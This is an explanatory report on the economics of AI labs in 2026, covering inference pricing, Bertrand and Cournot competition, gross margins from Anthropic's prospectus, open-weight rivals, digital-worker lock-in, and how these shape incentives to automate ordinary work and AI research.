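# Incentives to automate labour and AI research when AI models compete on price

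## How AI models are sold and who gains from automation

Labs, the companies that develop AI models, earn most of their revenue by charging for the use of those models. Several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell models that can do many of the same tasks, such as writing software or reviewing contracts. When buyers can switch easily between similar products, sellers tend to cut prices towards the cost of running the models. Economists, investors and AI forecasters disagree about how this affects the incentive to automate. The money a lab makes above its running costs pays for its research, so low prices could leave less money for improving AI. But low prices also give every other company more reason to hand work to AI.

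Broad automation is the use of AI to do ordinary work across the economy. AI research automation is the use of AI to do AI research, which a lab can do for itself regardless of what it charges customers. Different people pay for and gain from each kind of automation, so a fall in prices may affect the two differently.

### What a lab sells

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters. Inference means running that file on specialised chips to answer a question or do a task. Labs mostly charge for it by the token, a fragment of text roughly the size of a syllable. *Anthropic*, the research firm Sacra's profile of the company that makes the Claude models, lists a price of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written for Sonnet 5.5, a faster and cheaper model, and five times as much for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic aims at long and demanding projects.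 A model working as an agent may read a whole code base, edit files, run tests and start again, so a single user can run up a large bill. Metered use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions, which start at $20 a month for an individual, brought in the rest.

Labs also build products on their models, such as the coding agent Claude Code, and charge for them in the same ways, by usage or subscription. This sometimes puts a lab in competition with its customers. Spellbook, which sells AI contract review, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra.

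### What a model costs

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) divide the costs of an AI model into three parts. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, costs the same whether the model then serves one customer or a billion. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular use, adds a smaller fixed cost each time. The third part is the marginal cost, the cost of serving one more unit, which is low and mostly pays for the computing needed for inference.

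Anthropic published real figures in the prospectus for its sale of shares in November 2026. The table below covers the first half of 2026. Revenue, the cost of serving customers and research spending come from *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The operating loss follows from Sacra's figures, and "everything else" is the remainder.

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
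|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.4 |
| Left after serving customers | 13.9 |
| Research and development | 9.7 |
| Everything else (sales, administration and so on) | about 4.9 |
| Operating loss | about 0.7 |

Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers but before research and training, was about 85%. The company still made a small loss, because research and overheads used up all of the $13.9 billion left after serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates a profit of $1.62 billion if pay in shares and some other non-cash charges are excluded. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing over the half-year, of which at most $2.4 billion went on paying customers' requests. The rest went on training, experiments and other uses.

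The "fixed" cost of developing a model recurs quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*). While a drug company can rely on one successful molecule for years, an AI lab has to start paying for the next model before the current one has earned much.

A lab's marginal cost also depends on whether it has spare computing capacity. Labs rent much of their computing far in advance. Tully counted seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. While some of that capacity is idle, one more request costs the lab almost nothing, because it owes the rent anyway. Once the capacity is full, the lab has to take chips away from research, turn the customer away, or rent more at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing,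 about half of its computing costs for the quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic told investors this computing "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. An extra request in those months probably cost more than the average one, so gross margin, which is an average, would overstate what the lab earned from it.

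### Private and social returns

Whether research is profitable for a lab depends on appropriability, which is how much of the gains from an improvement its funder can keep. The private return on research is what the lab that paid for it gets back, and the social return is what everyone gets, including customers and rival labs.

Suppose a lab with a quarter of the market could spend $200 million to find a method that would cut the industry's inference bill by $1 billion a year. While only the inventor uses the method, it saves $250 million a year. If rivals copy it after six months and prices then fall by the amount saved, the inventor will have kept about $125 million, which is $75 million less than it spent. Customers then gain $1 billion a year. A lab that cares only about profit would not start the project, even though society would recover the cost in about seven months.

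A lab can also gain more from research than society does. Suppose it spends the same $200 million on a slightly better model, which shifts $500 million of profit to it from rival labs but makes customers only $50 million better off. The lab comes out $300 million ahead, while society loses $150 million. So competing labs don't necessarily do too little research, and some of the later disagreement is about which of these two cases is more common.

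It is uncertain how much of the total gain the labs could collect. Anthropic's prospectus refers to the more than $40 trillion of economic value that knowledge workers generate each year, but Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, objects that this differs from the revenue open to model providers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, annualised, is less than 0.2% of the $40 trillion. The comparison is loose, since AI does only a small part of that work so far, but it gives a sense of the gap between the value of work and the income of the firm that automates it.

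### Three separate decisions

Arguments about "the incentive to automate" often run together three choices, which different people make on different grounds.

When a lab decides how much to spend on better models, it weighs the cost against both the profit it would gain from them and the profit it would lose without them. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, the potential loss may be larger than the potential gain.

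A lab also chooses whether AI does that research, and this choice can differ from its choice of budget. A lab with a shrinking budget might automate to save money, while a lab with a huge budget might keep people in charge because the AI isn't good enough yet or because it doesn't trust the results. The market price of AI has little direct effect on this choice, since a lab doesn't pay its own list price. It gives up the computing or, when capacity is short, the customers it could have served with that computing. Automation can still matter a great deal to a lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan built around "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

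Adopters, the firms that buy AI services for use in their own work, make the third choice, which is whether to replace labour with AI. They compare wages with the full cost of the alternative. For Korinek and Vipra, the practical question is how many inferences per hour it takes to replace a worker, and at what cost. The OECD, an intergovernmental economics organisation, warns in *Artificial Intelligence markets* that agents use so many more tokens per task that the effective cost of using AI may rise even as the price per token falls. Adopters also have to reorganise work, prepare data and train staff, which can take years.

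A price cut therefore encourages customers to adopt AI, but leaves labs with less money for research unless they sell much more. It has little effect on whether labs should use AI or people to do that research.

### Who gets the value of an automated task

Suppose settling one disputed invoice costs a firm $10 in wages. An AI model can do it for a $5 fee, and the firm spends another $1 checking the result. The lab pays $2 of that fee to a cloud company, which owns the data centre and bought the chips. Electricity, buildings and chip manufacturing cost $1 of that $2, and the cloud company and the chipmaker keep the other $1 as profit. Society used to spend $10 of labour on the invoice and now spends $2 of resources, $1 on checking and $1 on computing, so automation frees $8.

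In the first two columns of the table below, the firm passes a quarter of its saving on to its customers. In the last column, its rivals have also automated, and competition forces the firm to pass on most of the saving.

| Who gains, per task | Model price $5 | Model price $3 | Model price $3, adopter's rivals automate too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud suppliers | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Lab | $3.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
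| Adopter | $3.00 | $4.50 | $1.00 |
| Final customer | $1.00 | $1.50 | $5.00 |
| Total | $8.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |

The lower price moves $2 from the lab to the adopter and its customers. The total stays at $8 because the work itself has not changed.

But the lab's share has to cover its research. To pay for a $3 billion research programme, the lab needs a billion such tasks at a model price of $5, or three billion at a price of $3. At $2, the lab's marginal cost, it would earn nothing towards the research however many tasks it sold.

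The total gain stays fixed only for a task that the firm would automate at either price. Consider a simpler task that costs $5 in wages and needs the same computing and checking. At a model price of $5, the firm would pay $6 in all to automate the task, so it would keep its worker. At $3, it would pay $4 and automate, for a total gain of $3. Lower prices can therefore increase the total gain by making more tasks worth automating, and sometimes the lab's revenue grows too. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by more than $5 billion because customers used much more.

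The table leaves out the effect on the worker. Society gains $8 per task only if the person who used to settle invoices finds other work worth the same $10. If their next job is worth only $7, society gains $5 per task. The adopter saves the same amount either way, so the difference doesn't affect its decision.

The suppliers' share in the example, $1, may be too low. OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025 list revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI thus paid Microsoft more than its own total revenue. These payments don't show how much Microsoft kept as profit, since it had to build data centres and buy chips. The chip market has few sellers. Nvidia accounted for 90% of sales of graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, in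 2023, according to the OECD. Fierce competition among labs does not by itself lower a chipmaker's prices.

### Who supplies models in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell most of the frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. They keep the parameters private, so customers can use the models only through these labs or cloud companies they have agreements with.

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run the model and sell access to it. Many of these developers are Chinese. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, in July 2026, and American hosting companies such as Fireworks sell access to it from data centres in the United States. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its own model on top of an earlier Kimi. Moonshot may earn little from either kind of use. 凤凰网's *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场*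 (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, puts Moonshot's annualised revenue at $200–300 million and that of DeepSeek, another open-weight developer, at $400–500 million. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes about $4 billion a year from its models, an amount Anthropic takes in over about three weeks.

Open-weight models are an extreme case of an investment that benefits society but earns its developer little. Korinek and Vipra note that copying a model costs almost nothing, so society benefits most when the model is given away. Someone still has to pay for the training. Meta could afford to release its Llama models for free because it makes its money from advertising, and because its early models were too weak to compete with the leading ones for paying customers.

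The large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) host models from both groups and also hold stakes in labs. Google has the most overlapping roles. It develops the Gemini models, designs its own chips, owns part of Anthropic, rents it computing power under a commitment of at least $121 billion, and sells Claude alongside Gemini on its cloud service.

Korinek and Vipra give reasons to doubt that so many suppliers will last. High fixed costs and low costs per use create economies of scale, so the more customers a model has, the less each must pay towards its training. There are also economies of scope, since one model can do many kinds of work. If the cost of a competitive model grows faster than the market, fewer labs can cover it. Suppose customers provide $12 billion a year above running costs and a frontier model costs $2 billion, which leaves room for six labs. If the market doubles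 each year while the cost triples (Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of about threefold growth in spending on computing), there is room for four labs after one year and two after the next. They describe this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They add a second force, in which the lab with the best internal models does research faster and pulls further ahead.

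They cautioned that a fast-growing market could offset all this, and so far it seems to have done so. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of a year earlier, while its computing costs were just over four times as high. But Anthropic is unusually successful and may have grown partly by taking business from rivals. Meanwhile, the OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight of them had a model that was the best available at its price, up from two about three years earlier, and a model typically kept that position for only a few months. The eight include developers of cheap models well below the frontier, so the count is better evidence of pressure on prices than of many developers competing at the frontier.

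People disagree about how price competition affects research and automation. Some expect Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical products undercut one another until prices fall to marginal cost, to leave labs unable to recover their research spending. Others expect a few labs with limited capacity to keep prices above marginal cost, as in Cournot competition, or think rivalry gives each lab a stronger incentive to improve. They also disagree about whether automating ordinary work or automating AI research would bring the larger reward.

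## The case that price competition removes labs' profits

AI could do much of the world's work while the companies that built it earn very little from selling it. People who expect this usually start from the Bertrand paradox, in which price competition can eliminate profits even with only two sellers.

### Two labs with the same model

Suppose labs A and B sell identical models that settle invoices, as in the earlier example. Settling one invoice costs either lab $2. Customers have a billion invoices a year, will pay up to $5 for each, and always choose the cheaper lab. Each lab has enough computing power to serve the whole market.

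If both labs charge $5, they split the customers, and each lab earns $3 on each of 500 million invoices, or $1.5 billion a year. But lab A could charge $4.99 and win every customer, which would nearly double its earnings to $2.99 billion. Lab B would then earn nothing, so it would cut its price to $4.98. The labs have the same reason to undercut each other at every price clearly above $2, because a tiny cut barely reduces a lab's profit per sale but doubles its sales.

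At $2 the cutting stops. A lab charging less would lose money on every invoice, and a lab charging more would have no customers. No other pair of prices lasts. If A charged $2 and B charged $3, for example, A would have all the customers and no profit, and would do better to raise its price to $2.99, which would give B a reason to undercut it. (If the labs can set prices only in whole cents, they may stop at $2.01, where each earns $5 million a year.)

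Now suppose each lab spent $1 billion to develop its model, which is obsolete after a year. The table shows what happens to each lab when both charge the same price.

| Price per invoice | Each lab's revenue | Cost of serving customers | Left over | After $1 billion of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $2.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion profit |
| $4 | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | Breaks even |
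| $3 | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion loss |
| $2 | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion loss |

The labs need to charge $4 to break even, but nothing keeps the price that high. The development money is a sunk cost, which a lab can't get back whatever it does next. At $3, each lab loses $500 million. A lab that cuts its price to $2.99 and takes the whole market reduces its loss to $10 million. The cut therefore looks sensible to each lab, and after enough cuts each loses the full $1 billion.

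The result depends on the two labs having the same costs and equally good models. If A could process an invoice for $1.50 while B still spent $2, A could charge just under $2, keep every customer and earn about $500 million a year. A better model would have a similar effect. A could profit from either advantage for as long as it lasted.

### Why a lab might not invest

A lab that expects this price war may decide not to build the model at all. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a paper on how automation can become self-fulfilling, gives the condition for a supplier to train a model:

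(price − marginal cost) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost

When price equals marginal cost, the left side is zero, so no amount of usage is enough. (The paper itself assumes that the supplier can charge more than marginal cost, so it doesn't predict that training will stop.)

A lab's best choice also depends on whether a rival has already built a model. Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, analysed the case where one firm moves first. Suppose lab A already has its model and lab B is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on an equally good one. If B goes ahead, the price falls to $2 and B loses the whole $1 billion. So B stays out, and A charges $5 and earns $3 billion a year before development costs. Even a sunk cost of one dollar would keep B out, because B expects to earn nothing after entering.

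So the threat of a fierce price war can lead to a monopoly with high prices. If the labs have to decide at the same time, another possible outcome is that each leaves the decision partly to chance. In the example, each lab would build with a probability of two-thirds, which gives a 44% chance that both build and lose $1 billion each, a 44% chance that only one builds and makes $2 billion, and an 11% chance that neither builds. Each lab's expected profit is zero.

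Under this theory, AI can still be profitable, but labs with identical models can't all be profitable at once. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in an appendix on markets with several model providers. Unless switching is hard for customers or each provider can serve only a limited number of them, providers cut prices until they earn nothing from their customers, then leave the market until only one remains.

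Real labs face this choice repeatedly, because they have to pay for a new model every few months, and several have kept paying. If the theory is right about where prices are heading, their investors either expect their own lab to be the survivor or are making a mistake.

Even the last surviving lab may not earn monopoly profits as long as somebody keeps releasing good open-weight models for free. Suppose all the labs but one have given up, and customers can also run an open-weight model for $2 per invoice. It makes more errors, so each invoice needs an extra $1 of checking. The surviving lab can then charge at most $3 per invoice, and earns $1 billion a year instead of $3 billion, which just covers the cost of developing its model.

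However, even if simultaneous investment doesn't pay, it doesn't follow that nobody will invest. Harrington, Iskhakov and colleagues (2010), in *A Dynamic Model of Leap-Frogging Investments and Bertrand Price Competition*, call this supposed result the Bertrand investment paradox and show that it fails when firms can choose when to invest. In their model, production technology keeps improving, and either of two firms can pay to adopt the latest version. Often one firm invests while the other waits. The firm that invests profits from its lower costs for a time, and is later overtaken. The model isn't a close match for AI labs, which have to make their own improvements rather than buy them from outside, but it shows that firms can keep investing under pure price competition.

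### If automated research makes every lab the same

One objection to this argument is that today's models aren't identical. Some people who expect AI to take over AI research think the differences will disappear.

An AI that can do AI research should be able to make improvements such as finding better training methods and writing faster software for running models. For any given chips and data, there is presumably a limit to how much these improvements can achieve, and many different designs probably come close to it. If several labs have AI capable of this work, each should eventually get near the limit, whatever design it started from. Their models would then do the same work at the same cost, and the Bertrand result would apply.

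The labs' running costs would converge too, because AI would write the software that serves the models to customers. Costs such as electricity and cooling would still differ, but every lab could lower them by moving its servers to a place like Iceland. Specialised models wouldn't protect profits much, since any lab with a sufficiently general AI could have it build the same ones. A lab that succeeded in automating research would therefore lose the profit it had hoped to make if its rivals succeeded as well.

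The assumption that labs have equal hardware is roughly right about the kind of chips they use, although Google designs its own and some Chinese labs can't get the best ones. It is less convincing about access to chips. Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, describes OpenAI and Anthropic in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* as junior partners in coalitions led by the cloud companies that supply them. Defenders of the convergence argument can reply that whoever has better hardware could rent it to everyone, so the profit would come from the hardware and not from the AI. Google does rent computing power to Anthropic. But a cloud company that also develops models can decide how much to rent out and at what price. Labs with the same kind of chip can also have very different numbers of them, which affects how much research their AI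 can do.

The assumption that labs have equal data is also only partly true. Much of the text that models learn from is public, but a lab with a popular coding agent can see which of its suggestions programmers accept. If such data made a model much better, the lab with the most users would pull ahead and attract still more users. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, found that generative AI seems to largely lack the powerful feedback loops of this kind found in search and social media. This favours convergence between labs, at least for now.

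The weakest assumption is that the labs get near the limit soon enough for it to matter. Suppose lab A is six months ahead of lab B, and each lab halves the cost of a task every six months. A's costs are then always half of B's. If automated research speeds up both labs so that costs halve every month, the same six-month lead makes A's costs one sixty-fourth of B's. B catches up only when A starts to run out of improvements. Automated research could therefore greatly widen the gap between the labs' relative costs before closing it. Faster research might also help B shorten the lead. If B stays one halving behind, A's costs remain half of B's. Nobody knows how far off the limit is, and each new generation of chips moves it.

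Labs could also become alike by copying one another, even if none has reached a limit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned of a "winner's curse" in which a model company may do all the hard work and still be "one copy away from being commoditized", Windows Central reported. He also described the opposite case, in which one model is used everywhere and learns continuously from all the data, which would end the contest in its owner's favour.

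Supporters of the convergence argument accept some exceptions. For example, the lab that first develops general AI might have a monopoly for three to six months and recover its investment in that time. In one version of the argument, the amount to recover is about $500 billion, based on a valuation of OpenAI. To recover it in time, the lab would have to earn money at a rate of $1–2 trillion a year, which is 15 to 30 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. This seems hard to do by selling access, since customers often take years to reorganise their work around AI. It would be more plausible if the lab could make money quickly by using the AI itself.

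A lab might also profit from data that nobody else has, by training specialised models on it or selling it to other labs. Bloomberg similarly makes large profits by selling data to hedge funds that compete fiercely with one another. The most worrying exception is that a lab could use a few months of dominance to gain lasting political power, after which its income would no longer depend on market prices.

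### Why selling inference may be a bad business

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Akash Kapur, a fellow at Princeton and the think tank New America, also expect inference prices to approach marginal cost. But they think runaway self-improvement is highly implausible. In their July 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, they predict that expensive training runs will eventually stop producing much better models, and that the labs will then sell much the same product.

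They argue that inference meets the conditions for the Bertrand result unusually well:

- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed at the frontier with similar models, and hundreds of public benchmarks make it easy for customers to see this. Open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of uses.
- Research ideas spread quickly, so labs spend similar amounts to reach a given quality. Inference costs are even more alike than training costs.
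- A lab can serve customers almost anywhere, while a railroad often had a local monopoly.
- Labs can change prices whenever they like. Collusion would be difficult because cheaper models just behind the frontier would win the customers.
- Switching costs are low, and routing tools let a customer send requests to different labs without rewriting its software.

*Contested Ground* gives the last point some support. It found that businesses were using several AI providers at once, probably because they remembered being locked in by earlier technology.

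Anthropic's gross margin of about 85% in the first half of 2026 suggests that it charges well above marginal cost. Narayanan and Kapur think such margins are weak evidence about the long run, because frontier models are still improving and computing power is temporarily scarce. They may be right, but this makes their prediction hard to test. High margins count against it only if they persist after progress slows and enough data centres have opened to end the shortage, and nobody knows when that will be.

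Labs can stop paying for training runs once the runs no longer pay off. A lab with no margin and no new model to train wouldn't necessarily go bankrupt, but it wouldn't recover what it had already spent. Investors who foresaw this would be less willing to fund the last few generations of models, so research would be affected before labs stopped training.

Narayanan and Kapur think falling prices hurt a lab only if they fall faster than its costs. If a lab's cost per invoice falls from $2 to $1 and its price from $3 to $2, it still earns $1 per invoice and will probably sell more. Narayanan and Kapur are also more optimistic about AI than some others who expect labs to struggle. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, sees a price war building and labs unable to recoup their costs, but also expects AI to do disappointingly little for productivity. If that is right, labs would lose money even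 without fierce competition, because customers wouldn't buy enough. Narayanan and Kapur expect AI to create enormous value, and doubt only that sellers of inference can keep much of it.

### What happened to earlier builders

Their other evidence comes from six industries that needed huge investments: railroads, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, they find, competition or regulation left the builders with thin margins, and many went bust. Investment in American railroads returned an estimated 15% a year up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity, but many of the companies later failed. In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices then crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock market value disappeared. Airlines typically have net margins of 2–4%, which often doesn't cover their cost of capital.

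Cloud computing and chip manufacturing are partial exceptions. Cloud companies made leaving expensive by charging customers to move their data out and signing them to contracts with minimum spending. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, has a near-monopoly on manufacturing the most advanced chips.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) draws the same lesson from railroads, utilities and telecoms, and predicts that most of AI's lasting value will go to its users. But it says individual labs may survive by doing something other than selling models.

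Kshirsagar disagrees about why the earlier builders earned so little. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railroad track, so the railroads hardly faced endless competition. But the law required them to serve all customers at reasonable rates, so they charged by weight and distance and couldn't demand a share of a farmer's profits. They also couldn't see which farms were doing well, and had neither the skills nor the freedom to take over farming. Electric utilities were regional monopolies, so a price war can't explain their low earnings, but regulators limited what they could charge. Telecoms companies mostly sold access at standard rates, knew little about which websites were succeeding, and did badly when they tried to compete with those sites.

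Most of these limits don't apply to AI. No regulator caps the price of a token. The companies that host models can see which applications use them heavily, and Microsoft and Google already sell competing software. So Kshirsagar thinks the owners of AI infrastructure may keep much more of the gains than railroads or utilities did.

The objection weakens the historical evidence, though not equally for every industry. Many railroads had already gone bankrupt by the time regulators gained real power over rates in the early twentieth century, and the telecoms crash looks like a simple case of too much capacity. The objection weakens the theory less. In the example with two labs, the price fell to $2 even though no regulator capped it. The freedom to charge more helps only a seller whose customers can't easily go elsewhere. Kshirsagar also expects the big cloud companies to benefit most and the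 labs that depend on them to be in a weak position, so the labs could lose their profits to their suppliers instead of their customers.

### Whether volume could make up for thin margins

Narayanan and Kapur argue that labs could not make up for tiny margins by selling more. They cite projections that companies will invest $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years, the industry would need $0.8–1.6 trillion of profit a year. At a net margin of 5%, which is higher than most airlines earn, this would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, and the higher figure is about a quarter of the world's GDP.

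This probably overstates the problem, because it seems to count the cost of the data centres twice. Net profit is normally what remains after depreciation, the amount a company deducts each year as its equipment loses value. An airline with a 3% net margin has already allowed for the cost of its planes. Similarly, an AI industry with a 5% net margin would be earning that 5% on top of recovering its investment in data centres.

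The calculation works if 5% is instead the margin before depreciation, so that the price barely exceeds the cost of running the data centres. At a 50% margin before depreciation, the industry would need $1.6–3.2 trillion of revenue a year. That is a tenth as much, but still about 24 to 47 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. (Neither version includes any return for investors beyond getting their money back.)

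Which margin is more realistic depends on how much computing capacity is idle. The owner of a half-empty data centre might accept any price that covers electricity and staff, as telecoms companies with unused fibre did, in which case a margin of about 5% is plausible. When capacity is full, the rent that labs pay for chips includes the cost of building the data centre. This rent is part of the labs' marginal cost, so customers would repay the builders even if the labs made no profit. The labs still could not recover what they spent on research.

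### Digital workers and lock-in

Narayanan and Kapur think the labs can escape price competition by selling something other than access to a model. ChatGPT and Claude Code are early examples, since customers can't switch products as easily as they switch models. The labs are also building software around their customers' own data and sending engineers to redesign how customers work. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* likewise describes labs rushing into applications as their general-purpose models become more standardised. How hard these products and services are to replace matters more than how a lab bills for them.

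The most ambitious version is the digital worker, an AI agent that a company uses more like an employee than a tool. Narayanan and Kapur's example is Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Such an agent could work with every team in a company and gradually learn things that nobody has written down. A company that replaced it would lose that knowledge, even if another lab's model were equally good.

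Suppose a firm uses lab A's digital worker to settle a million invoices a year. Lab B offers an identical digital worker at $2 per invoice, which is its marginal cost. But moving to B would cost the firm $3 million, because it would have to reconnect its systems, rebuild the agent's memory and retrain its staff. Spread over three years, that is $1 per invoice. Lab A can therefore charge almost $3 and keep the customer.

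A may still not make money overall. Before the firm chose a supplier, both labs knew that winning it would be worth up to $3 million, and each could have offered a discount of up to that amount. If they compete hard enough at this stage, the discounts use up the later profit. Stiglitz makes the same point about new products in general, arguing that competition to be first can be fierce enough to use up most of the reward. A lab still profits if customers underestimate how hard it will be to leave, or if it has a cheaper way of reaching them. Microsoft and Google may have the advantage here, since they can add AI to software that businesses already pay for.

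In *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, Kshirsagar and Chen (2026) argue that alliances of labs and cloud companies can use low prices at this early stage to lock in business customers, who would then stay even if models became interchangeable and better alternatives appeared. This could shut out newcomers even if the early discounts had left the established labs with little profit.

Lock-in changes which kind of automation is profitable for a lab. A lab that sells digital workers competes for what its customers spend on wages, which is far more than the IT budgets it competes for when it sells access to a model. A lab that expected no lasting profit from inference would still have a strong reason to automate ordinary jobs, and might spend more on fitting AI into workplaces and less on improving the model.

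Labs might also charge for results, for example with a fee for each customer complaint they resolve, and so collect part of the wages saved. Narayanan and Kapur think this is unlikely in the short term because results are hard to measure. With a fee per complaint, customers would pack several problems into one complaint, and the AI company would be tempted to close complaints without solving them.

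Firms have reason to be careful about buying digital workers. At first, the $10 cost of settling an invoice by hand limits what a lab can charge. Once the employees who did this work have been let go or have forgotten how to do it, returning to human labour also means hiring and training people, so the lab can charge more. Narayanan and Kapur expect businesses to resist digital workers more than any other AI product for reasons like this. Firms might insist on being able to take their data and the agent's memory with them if they switch suppliers, or automate only the tasks they could hand back to people. The second precaution in particular would slow the replacement of labour, even while models were cheap.

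## The case that a few labs will keep their profits

Labs might stay profitable just by selling access to their models, provided there are only a few labs and their models differ. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei expects three or four labs to share the market, because a newcomer would need enormous sums of money and rare skills. He compares this with cloud computing, where a few companies earn margins that are neither huge nor zero. He thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which should help the labs.

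Amodei had an interest in persuading investors of this, because Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months later. He wouldn't discuss Anthropic's finances and used made-up round numbers instead. Still, his example shows how a lab could lose money for years without having a bad business.

### How a lab can lose money on profitable models

In one of Amodei's examples, a lab spends $1 billion training a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion after its training cost. But that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the next model, so the lab loses $7 billion. If the new model's revenue and running costs are ten times as large and the lab then spends $100 billion on its successor, the loss grows to $70 billion, even though every model so far has been profitable.

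The lab becomes profitable when training costs grow more slowly. The table covers the year the first model brings in its $4 billion, and varies only the cost of the next model.

| Cost of the next model | Left after serving customers | Lab's result for the year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion loss |
| $3 billion | $3 billion | Breaks even |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion profit |

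So the lab breaks even if each model costs three times as much as the last. Amodei said that the industry's computing was growing about threefold a year. He expects this to slow down because he thinks the economy will grow only 10–20% a year, even with very capable AI. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo, cites an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, and with one new model a year, Amodei's imaginary lab would already make a small profit.

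The example assumes that customers will pay for a model for long enough. Patel objected that a lab which stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, 2026) measured something close to this on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. A frontier model's share of revenue there typically halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% within a year. Newer models from rival labs take about four-fifths of the lost share.

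But total spending on the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, so the median frontier model still on sale after a year was bringing in only 8% less money than before. Fast market growth can therefore offset a model's rapid loss of market share. If the market stopped growing, a model whose revenue halved every twelve weeks would bring in only about 17 weeks' worth of its early revenue over the rest of its life. The decline is probably slower among large companies that negotiate contracts instead of buying through OpenRouter.

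### Dividing computing between research and customers

Amodei's other example is a lab that pays $100 billion a year for computing and plans to use half of it for training and half for customers. The customers' half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. But the lab has to order its computing a year or two ahead, before it knows how much customers will want. Any computing that customers don't use goes to research. The table adds two cases in which the lab guesses demand wrong.

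| $ billion a year | Demand half as high as expected | Demand as expected | Demand 50% higher than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| Computing for customers | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Computing for research | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Profit or loss | 25 loss | 50 profit | 125 profit |

A lab makes a large profit if it underestimates demand, but it has little computing left for research. If it overestimates demand, it has plenty of computing for research but loses money, and a big enough mistake could destroy it. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing a year and its revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported that this risk was Amodei's reason for spending less than some competitors.

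In this example, a lab is profitable if the percentage of its computing used for research is lower than its gross margin. Research uses 50% of the computing, and the gross margin is 67%. Anthropic met this condition in the first half of 2026, when it used at least 73% of its computing for research and other internal purposes and had a gross margin of about 85%. It still made a small operating loss because it also had to pay for salaries, sales and other non-computing costs, which the condition leaves out.

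Patel asked why a lab that believed in rapid AI progress wouldn't put more than half of its computing into research. Amodei replied that the returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in training computing yields a similar improvement. Raising spending on training from $50 billion to $70 billion would bring only about 15% of that improvement. Freeing up the extra $20 billion would mean giving up $60 billion of revenue, which would turn the lab's $50 billion profit into a $10 billion loss. But a lab that did no research would fall behind and lose its customers. The best split is therefore somewhere in between, and Amodei used half as a convenient figure.

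Logarithmic returns are a good reason not to spend everything on research, but they don't determine the best split. At an even split, moving $1 billion from serving customers to training means serving 2% fewer requests and doing 2% more training. This raises revenue only if customers will pay over 2% more per request for the better model. They might, if a small improvement lets the AI finish a job it used to fail at.

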